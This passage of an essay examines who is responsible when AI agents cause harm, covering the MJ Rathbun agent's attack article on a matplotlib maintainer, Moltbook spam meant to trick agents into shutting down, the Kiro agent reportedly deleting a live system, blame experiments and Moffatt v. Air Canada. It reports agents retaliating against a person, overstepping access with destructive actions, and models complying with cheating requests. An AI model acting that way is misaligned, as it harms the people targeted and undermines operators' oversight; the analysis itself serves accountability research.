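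This is a good reason to treat what an agent does in character, such as publishing a manifesto, as the agent's behaviour. But the argument doesn't show that the agent came up with the role. Alexander says that if owners give orders such as "Start a religion", the result is "just order execution". He found only four people or agents discussing their prompts, most of which amounted to instructions to be provocative or go viral. An owner who gives a prompt like that is responsible for the goal of getting attention, while the agent chooses how to get it.

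Whether a human prompted a post matters most when the post can do harm. An account named after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spammed comment threads with text meant to trick other agents into shutting themselves down. Its owner said he had asked the agent to save the environment and that it had started the spam campaign on its own. Alexander didn't believe him, partly because the plan was beyond anything he had seen such agents do. His doubt was reasonable in February 2026, but models have since become far more capable, so the same inference would be weak now. Whether the owner or the agent came up with the plan, the spam would have done the same harm to anyone whose agent it shut down, and the owner could have switched the account off.

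## MJ Rathbun: an attack article and its anonymous operator

Studies of Moltbook used the timing and style of thousands of posts to try to work out who was behind them. The MJ Rathbun case involves one agent and one article. The agent's operator eventually described what they had done, but it is still uncertain whether the agent or the operator decided on the attack.

### The rejected code

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent and, by the agent's measurement, made an operation take 36% less time. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. *The AI agent that bit back*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, explains that matplotlib had just begun to require a human contact who could take responsibility for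 each contribution. The maintainers had also reserved this task for new programmers. They later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

The agent then published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", an article of about 1,100 words, on its blog and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), logs what the agent did, including the commands it used to "Research the target". Under the heading "Counterattack", the post lists writing a "scathing blog post" and making it "a permanent public record". The agent later posted an apology but left the article online.

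Shambaugh told the story in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In the first, he wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this". Willison (2026) also thought the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection itself, and noted the crustacean emoji on its profile, a common sign of OpenClaw. 404 Media was more cautious in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, saying that nobody could tell from the public information whether an agent had acted alone or a human was posing as one.

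### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog quotes their explanation. They called the project "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran the agent on a virtual machine isolated from their own data and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. They told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders, and blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code.

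By this account, the operator supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words. When it told them that someone had commented on its code, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They say they neither ordered the attack nor read the article before it went online. After the agent reported that the article had been badly received, they told it, "you should act more professional". One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" left out by mistake. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* treats the statement as a denial.

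Even if all of this is true, the operator made decisions that led to the article. They told the agent to stop consulting them. They had also told it to write publicly about its GitHub dealings, so they should have expected a post about a rejection. But they say they never asked it to research the maintainer or attack him personally.

OpenClaw's built-in instructions may have conflicted with the operator's. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an October paper on a model for personal devices, prints a version that tells the agent to put human oversight first and to "pause and ask" if instructions conflict. If OpenClaw used similar wording in February, the operator's "dont ask me" undercut it.

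### Who wrote the persona file

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It opens, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, "call things out" and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safety training).

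The file also contains instructions against what the agent did: "Charm over cruelty" and, under "The Only Real Rule", "Don't be an asshole". But *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code, found that the program relies on the model to interpret such rules and has no hard-coded check when the agent uses a tool. If the model took the rejection as bullying, nothing in the software would have stopped it from publishing.

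Two lines in the file look human-written because of their mistakes. The opening has "Your" instead of "You're", and an instruction to support free speech has "ammendment" instead of "amendment". Shambaugh thinks many of the other lines read like AI text. That is weaker evidence that the agent wrote them, since the operator could have asked a model to draft the file or copied it from someone else before the agent ran.

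The agent could edit the file, which still included OpenClaw's standard invitation to "evolve" it. Edits can compound, because a line the agent adds after reading something influences its next edit. The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The site's instructions, as *Form Without Function* quotes them, encouraged agents to be sociable, for example to "be the friend who shows up". If Moltbook made the agent combative, other agents' posts are a likelier cause than these instructions.

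The operator said they did not know when the lines headed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file or changed. The sentence under the second heading contains the misspelling "ammendment", which a language model is unlikely to produce unprompted. The agent may have added the heading to the operator's sentence, but the operator more likely wrote both. The operator also had a motive to blame drift, because drift would make the combative persona look like an accident.

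The file told the agent to notify the user of any change. If the agent obeyed, the operator's messages would have shown which lines it added. In a post about its configuration, the agent left open who wrote the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

### Shambaugh's odds

In his fourth post Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Who decided on the attack |
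|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction, review or approval | 75% | The agent, using a persona that the operator had made combative or that had drifted through self-editing |
| The operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator, alone or by accepting the agent's plan |
| A human posed as an agent | 5% | A person who wrote the article or got it from a chatbot |

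He did not divide the 75% between the two origins of the persona. He thought the persona probably came from both, with the operator writing several lines and the agent adding to them.

The evidence is much better at ruling out a human impostor than at showing whether the operator gave an order.

| Evidence | Agent or human impostor? | Acting alone or under orders? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Strongly favours an agent | Almost no help |
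| Long posts in an AI style, in quick succession | Argues against writing by hand, but fits a person using a chatbot | No help |
| The operator's denial | Slightly favours an agent | Little help, since an operator who gave the order could also deny it |
| The persona file | Favours an agent, if genuine | Favours acting alone, if genuine, by supplying a motive |
| The operator's anonymity and six-day delay | No help | Slightly favours orders, but also fits embarrassment |
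| Misspellings in the persona file | No help | No help, but they suggest the operator wrote those lines |

The first row comes from the agent's public GitHub records, which Shambaugh charted for his third post on The Shamblog with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The agent worked at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and published the article eight hours into that period. A person could hardly have kept up that schedule by hand. But the chart would look the same if an operator had taken ten seconds to type "write something about this guy" and then left the agent to run. As on Moltbook, we can't use timing to rule out a single instruction from a human.

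Bayes' rule shows that the chart provides little evidence about orders. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an investigator starts with the beliefs in the second column and estimates how likely such a run would be under each explanation. Multiplying each belief by the matching likelihood and dividing by the sum of the products, 0.382, gives the new beliefs.

| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of such a run | Product | Belief after |
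|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted alone | 40% | 50% | 0.200 | 52% |
| Operator gave one instruction | 40% | 45% | 0.180 | 47% |
| Human typed everything | 20% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.5% |

A human typist becomes very unlikely, but the odds between the other two explanations move only from 1:1 to 10:9. Shambaugh's figures of 75% and 20% give odds of 3.75:1. To move from 10:9 to those odds, the investigator would need other evidence that is about 3.4 times as likely if the agent acted alone as it is under the other explanation (3.75 ÷ (10/9)).

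It is hard to tell from the public record whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. But an operator who had ordered the attack could have had second thoughts once it drew criticism. The article also stayed online after the apology, which he takes as a sign that no operator was present. The operator contradicts this, saying that the agent told them about the backlash and they replied.

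Évelyne, a reader of the blog, argued that a person was probably role-playing through the agent, because the attack's tone differed so sharply from that of the agent's other posts. Another reader noted that Shambaugh had cited the agent's website when he rejected the code, which gave the agent an obvious reason to reply there. The rejection was also unusual for the agent, so a change of tone would not be surprising.

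The persona file is the best evidence that the agent acted alone, but we have to trust the operator that it is authentic. The agent had posted a nearly identical copy on its blog, without the last few lines. The operator could also publish there, so the two copies don't independently confirm each other.

Shambaugh's 75% estimate therefore relies heavily on his sense of how hands-off such operators usually are, and on believing this operator's account. His judgement is reasonable, but someone who trusted the operator less could put the chance that the operator ordered the article at 40% without contradicting any of the public evidence.

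The 5% probability he gives to a human impostor may be too high. He supports that explanation by citing Ning Li's Moltbook study, which he says estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the site's activity. But Li's figure was for authors with irregular timing, who were not necessarily posing as bots, and MJ Rathbun's timing was regular.

### Whether it matters who decided

Shambaugh thinks people care too much about whether a human ordered the attack. In his second post, he argued that if a human did, one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people without being traced, and if nobody did, software attacked a person who stood in its way. The damage to the target is the same in both cases. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article.

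The news site Ars Technica's response to its own mistake supports Shambaugh's argument. Its report on the incident attributed quotes to him that an AI tool had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site admitted the error, so readers knew whom to blame without finding out how much of the work the AI had done. Nobody took responsibility for the agent's article in that way, which is why Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator.

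A reader called "ag" replied that "who actually did it is very important", because uncertainty lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error. Ag is right about fault and deterrence. An operator who orders an attack deserves more blame than one who fails to supervise, and fear of being identified might stop them. That fear is less likely to deter a careless operator, who doesn't expect an attack. Software that requires a person's approval before publishing would be a better safeguard against carelessness, provided the operator can't simply turn that requirement off.

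Who decided on the attack also affects what the incident teaches about AI models. Shambaugh calls it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". That description fits only if the agent chose to attack. If the operator ordered the article, the incident is a case of misuse, and developers would need to ask why the model did not refuse. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites, but "ag" doubted that this meant much, since a user could instead ask for an emotional response to discrimination.

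Public records of the incident do not clearly separate these possibilities. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both an "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun itself as deployers, as if the agent had deployed itself. It also lists Moltbook as one of the system's developers, although Moltbook was only a forum the agent had visited. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), an opinion piece on responsibility for such harms, says the agent researched and published the article and introduces the human operator in parentheses.

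### The records that would settle it

| Record | Who held it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between operator and agent | The operator | Whether anyone ordered or approved the attack |
| Dated copies of SOUL.md | The operator | When each line appeared and, with the agent's logs, who added it |
| Requests sent to the model during those two hours | The provider whose model was running | The persona file and conversation as the model received them |
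| Account, login and payment details | GitHub, the hosting company and the model providers | Who the operator is |

The operator held the most useful records. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that OpenClaw stores all its data on the user's machine, with no central server. This data can include months of private messages, which an intruder could extract from an exposed installation, a security researcher told Krebs on Security (2026). But according to a notice on MJ Rathbun's GitHub profile, the operator had deleted the virtual machine and its contents were unrecoverable. Even a surviving copy would need checking, because *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* found that users can alter OpenClaw's logs.

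The model providers may be a better source. The provider in use that night received the persona file along with the agent's working context, which should have included any recent order from the operator. Switching providers spread the agent's history across several companies, but the attack took about two hours, so one company's records might be enough. An investigator would have to identify the company and, if it had kept the requests, obtain them with the operator's consent or a court order.

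If the investigator could identify the model, they could test how much the persona file mattered. They would give the same rejection many times to an agent with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and to one with MJ Rathbun's, and count the attack articles each wrote. If the agent with MJ Rathbun's file often wrote attacks without being told to, Shambaugh's 75% estimate would look more reasonable. The test could not show whether the operator had also sent a message that night.

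### Suing an unknown operator

If Shambaugh sued for defamation in the United States, he could name the operator as "John Doe" and ask the court to order GitHub or the hosting company to identify the account holder. Many US courts require some evidence that the claim has merit before they will unmask an anonymous speaker. Shambaugh would have to point to false statements of fact, but much of the article is opinion about his motives. His strongest examples would be the details that he says the agent invented and presented as true.

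Shambaugh would also have to prove fault, which depends partly on who decided on the attack. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. The operator might argue that Shambaugh was a public figure in disputes over matplotlib. If the operator never read the article, as they say, they could hardly have known that its details were false, which would be a strong defense against a claim of actual malice. It would be a much weaker defense against a claim of negligence, because they let the agent publish without reading its posts and told it not to ask.

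The operator wrote, "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided", which begins a defence based on the agent's autonomy. That defence doesn't cover the operator's own conduct after the agent reported the backlash, when they could have read the article and taken it down. They kept the agent running for six days and, Shambaugh notes, never explained why.

A claim against a model provider would be harder still. Shambaugh would have to identify the model that wrote the article, then show that its provider was at fault for text that someone else's software published. Proving fault is difficult even when the company is known and runs the AI tool itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google over statements its AI tools generated. The suit raises a "sensational" theory of how to prove actual malice.

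Shambaugh published his rebuttal within about a day, which may also have reduced any damages he could claim. He believes the rebuttal has protected his reputation so far. There was no sign of a lawsuit over the article by early December 2026. Other cases may clarify the law first, including a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content, which Satterfield's *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (2026) discusses.

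## Experiments on whom people trust and blame

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun told it not to consult them. Many other agents ask a person before acting, but experiments on supervision show that people approve much of what a machine proposes even when they have reason to refuse. Other experiments have tested whom people blame afterwards, and how readily people use a machine to avoid giving an explicitly dishonest instruction.

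### Following a machine's prompts

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a basic simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said that the gauges and map were always right.

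The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six others it gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted. Missing an event because the aid is silent is called an error of omission, and following a wrong prompt despite contrary evidence is called an error of commission.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
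| Wrong prompts obeyed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because the aid was right about most events. This makes automation bias hard to remove, since someone who checks every prompt avoids the errors but loses much of the help.

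Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have seen from five other indicators that there was no fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Supervisors' accounts of how carefully they check a machine are therefore weak evidence of what they do.

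The strength of automation bias depends on who is checking the AI's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four exceptions tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, while many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they held more favourable views of AI. An employee who approves refunds all day knows the job, which should help them catch errors, but having a queue to clear may make them less likely to do the extra work of correcting the AI.

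Deferring to a machine is different from misjudging who decided. Skitka's students obeyed the aid's prompts but knew that the aid had produced them. People who read Moltbook deferred to nobody, yet many were wrong about who had chosen a post's subject. But deference can lead to misattribution when a person approves an agent's proposal without much thought and the system records the approval as that person's decision.

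### Approving what an agent proposes

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well ordinary people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, watched a simulated assistant handle a day of email, appointments and travel. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

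| Who gave permission | Participants | Excess actions approved, of those shown to the participant | Excess actions that went ahead, of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 40% | 40% |
| A model for routine actions, the participant for the rest | 44 | 46% | 46% |
| The participant's own standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 35 | 67% | 60% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Their "never" rules had already screened out some actions they would have refused, which could inflate the 67%. But the 60% in the last column covers all seven actions and is still well above the first group's 40%. Yan also weakened the comparison by recruiting extra people for the standing-rules group alone after random assignment had ended.

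Some of these approvals were probably sincere. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. But 35% let it read their private messages, and it is harder to believe that they all wanted that. They averaged about eight seconds per decision (142 seconds for 18 actions), so few can have thought about it for long.

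In the standing-rules group, 148 excess actions went ahead, and a participant had approved 133 of them at the time. An auditor who read only the approval log would attribute 90% of the overreach to humans, although the assistant had thought of all of those actions. The auditor would be largely right if the participants had considered the actions and wanted them, but would understate the assistant's autonomy if they had approved them by reflex. The log looks the same in both cases, but how long each person took and how often they refused would help to distinguish them. This is why it mattered that the staff who prompted Luna to recommend a dismissal had also overruled it on a hire.

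Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes users likely to approve requests reflexively. Their paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. Users must pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for consent, users stop paying attention, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Long reliance on the agent also erodes the skills needed to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotation of supervisors and training in recognising fatigue.

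Yan's results only partly fit this account. People who answered 18 requests refused more of the excess actions than people who answered about 11, so fewer interruptions did not lead to more careful decisions. However, the session lasted about 11 minutes, so the experiment could not have detected fatigue that takes days to develop.

A person who approves an AI's choice may not feel that they decided anything. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten simulated emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose. An AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and disabled any others as unsafe. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever participants did. Those with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt no less responsible than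 those with six. Participants with one action could reject it but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions.

A firm that offers its supervisor one button therefore gets a log that records a human decision and a supervisor who believes the system decided. The firm would also struggle to meet the European Union's requirement that overseers of high-risk AI stay alert to automation bias. It is less clear from the experiment whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract reports no change in how they rated the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

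### Blame when the AI chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied outsiders' judgements in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. About 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

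| Version of the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the user 37 points less when the AI chose the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Participants were evidently willing to blame a human who acted at a distance, as long as they knew the human had specified the wrongful act.

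A hidden instruction conceals the fact that people specified the method. In the invented shop, staff did so when they told the agent to refuse refunds to customers who asked only once. A customer who hasn't seen that instruction would presumably judge the case as if the agent had chosen to refuse, and blame the staff far less than if she had read it. This is an inference from experiments with stories about bank hacking, in which the experimenters told participants truthfully who did what.

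In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people assigned less causal responsibility to the user, but no less to the AI, when the story included the AI's developer. Headlines that leave out the staff behind an agent's decision could distort judgements in a similar way.

Under American law, an AI system cannot be a defendant, so jurors cannot assign it a share of the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the participants to divide the fault again among the other three.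 In 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured the change, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user.

The range is too wide to say how common this is, but even a small shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a juror moves five percentage points of fault from the AI to her. In most US states she would receive $95,000. In the few that keep contributory negligence, she would receive nothing, because that rule bars recovery by a victim with any share of the fault. Real jurors hear lawyers argue and then deliberate, which might correct the mistake or spread it.

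### Describing an AI as having a mind

Persona files often give agents names and personalities. If this makes people see a mind in the agent, they might blame it more and the company less. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this in three studies. In the first, 180 people read about real-life AI failures. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it more responsibility and the company less, but this correlation can't show which belief caused the other.

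In the second study, Joo varied how the AI was described. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars, and who had put hospital staff in the wrong order for vaccines. Others read about a nameless program that made the same mistake. The personal details raised the AI's average fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03 on a 7-point scale, but they did not lower anyone else's rating. The company's rating was slightly higher with the details than without them (6.04 against 5.63), although that difference could easily be due to chance.

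The third study did find a shift away from the company. In it, 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility for an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. Describing the AI as a guitar-playing character called Tony raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. But because the shares had to add up to 100%, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Both results were also significant at the usual threshold only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Participants also read that Tony "can make intentional decisions", so the description made a claim about who decided as well as giving the AI a personality.

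There is reasonable evidence that people blame an AI somewhat more when it has a personality, but little evidence that they blame the company less. Even Tony received less blame than the company. An AI's apparent independence may affect blame more than its charm does. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit for an outcome when it behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not contributed to the task.

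### Getting a machine to cheat without telling it to

The experiments described so far concern honest mistakes about who decided. People can also deliberately make it seem that the machine chose the dishonest act. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) measured how often they do. In the first of its main studies, 597 people each had ten die rolls to report and earned the reported number in US cents for each roll. Nobody else saw the rolls, so they could lie without being caught. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it.

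| How the participant controlled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Made them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

When participants had to write down the false numbers, 25% cheated, compared with 85% when they used the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated cheated at almost the same rates.

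Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to see themselves that way, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine. Alternatively, some participants may not have realised what the profit setting would do, in which case they deserve less blame. The researchers got similar results when they relabelled the dial to run from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit". That rules out a quirk of the original wording, but it doesn't prove that everyone foresaw the false reports.

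The 85% figure applies only to vague goals. In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as they would in a system prompt. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, similar to the share in the group that wrote explicit rules. Participants asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant.

When instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human assistants complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about tax, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models are several generations old, and current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance more than any other safeguard tested.

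A vague goal makes people more willing to obtain a dishonest result, and Carro and Lagnado found that observers blame a person less for an act when the machine chose the method. An operator who tells an agent to "go viral", or a manager who tells one to cut refund costs, may therefore be more willing to accept dishonesty and be blamed less for it. Nobody has tested the two effects together, and hacking a bank, the act studied in one experiment, is much worse than misreporting a die roll, the act studied in the other. Still, an investigator who finds only a harmless-sounding goal in an agent's instructions should not conclude that the people who wrote it had no part in the method. They may have known what the agent would do, or seen the results and left the goal in place.

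### The moral crumple zone and the Kiro outage

A firm can also shift blame the other way, from its machine to the nearest employee. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, a person blamed for a system they barely controlled protects the reputation of the system and its maker.

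Elish's idea is based on case studies, and experiments support it only unevenly. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues studied crashes in which a human and an automated driver shared control of a car. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people blamed the automated driver less when both made mistakes. But a later study by Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation it tested. Carro and Lagnado's results are closer to Elish's idea. When they swapped the roles of the human and the AI in the bank-hacking story, participants judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both had done the same thing.

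A dispute at Amazon in early 2026 may be an example. In February the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had let its coding agent Kiro change a live system in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the employees' account that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. A senior employee told the Financial Times there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", after engineers let an agent work without intervention.

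Amazon replied that the cause was "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI". According to TechTarget, it said the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. In its full statement, included in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false" and argued that misconfigured access can cause trouble with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not". Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to the Financial Times story *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*.

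Both accounts of the cause can be true. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, so the access settings contributed. If the employees are right, Kiro also chose a drastic repair that nobody had asked for. The phrase "user error, not AI" wrongly implies that a faulty setting rules out a decision by the agent. Amazon's comparison with other tools is accurate about the permissions but overlooks Kiro's choice, since an ordinary program with excessive access does not decide to delete what it was supposed to fix. To test how much the agent mattered, Amazon could repeatedly give Kiro and experienced engineers the same fault and the same access in a copy of the system, and count how often each deleted it.

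Whether the engineer was in a moral crumple zone depends on what they knew and controlled. If they knowingly gave Kiro wide access and turned off its requests for approval, they had control and deserve some of the blame. If they did not know their permissions were so broad, and Kiro acted before they could object, calling it "user error" blames the person closest to the failure for a problem with the company's set-up. The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review of such changes mandatory only after the incidents, which suggests a gap in the company's safeguards as well as one person's slip. The Financial Times also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding tasks, so engineers were under some pressure to rely on it.

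Amazon did not publicly name the engineer, and "user" could also cover whoever set the permissions, so the case is not the strongest example of Elish's idea. But Amazon developed the agent, deployed it and employed the engineer. It also sells Kiro to other companies, which gave it a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the product worked as designed. The employees who spoke to the newspaper were anonymous and may have had their own grievances about AI tools. As of February 2026, the public had both accounts but no logs to check them against.

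### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied whether staff secretly edited an agent's instructions. Carro and Lagnado come closest, but their participants knew who had chosen the method. The people affected in the cases of Grok and the invented shop did not know. It is still unknown how wrong they were and what information would have corrected them.

An experiment could recreate the shop. The researchers would first run a replay test to find out what the line about asking twice does. Participants would then ask a real AI agent for a refund, with a small payment at stake, and the agent, with that line in its instructions, would refuse most of them. The researchers would ask each refused participant how likely the agent would have been to refuse the same request a week earlier, before any change the shop might have made to the agent's instructions.

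That question has a right answer, unlike questions about blame. In the shop example, at most 10 of the 85 refused customers (about 12%) would have been refused under the old instructions. If participants put the chance at 60% on average, they would be overstating the agent's autonomy by at least 48 percentage points. Some runs should use an edit that has no effect, to check whether people start to blame the staff for every refusal once they hear of an edit.

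The researchers would vary what the participants learn. One group would see only the conversation. Another would also read a general notice that the shop gives its agent instructions, a third would see the dated edit, and a fourth would see the edit with the replay result. All of them would rate the agent, the staff and the developer separately for cause and for blame, because Joo's results changed when shares had to total 100%. The researchers could also vary whether the shop's edit appears in a plain log or next to the refusals it caused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study in which 80 people made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, made a similar comparison. Two of its four screens contained identical facts, one as a chronological log and the other with related events linked.

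Ratings of this kind vary a lot from person to person, so the groups would need to be fairly large. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, ratings of how much the user had caused the harm had a standard deviation of about 33 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 33² / 10² ≈ 171 people, or 684 for all four.

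A second version could test the opposite error. The agent would propose each refusal and an employee would approve it within two seconds. Some participants would see only that a named employee had approved the refusal. Others would also see how long the approval took and that the same employee had approved the previous 200 proposals unchanged. If these details made participants much more likely to say that the agent had decided, a log showing only the approval would be misleading people about who made the decision.

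## Air Canada, California and English law: when the firm blames the machine

After the Kiro outage, Amazon blamed a person's settings rather than its agent. In a small claim that ended in February 2024, Air Canada had tried something closer to the opposite by denying liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. California's legislators later cited the case when they banned the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

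### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but he and the airline could not agree on a refund.

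Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission".

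The famous phrase is therefore Rivers's summary of the argument. A BBC article presented it as the airline's own words, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced that passage in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). As Rivers reports it, the airline's argument covered human representatives too, so it was not mainly about the chatbot's autonomy.

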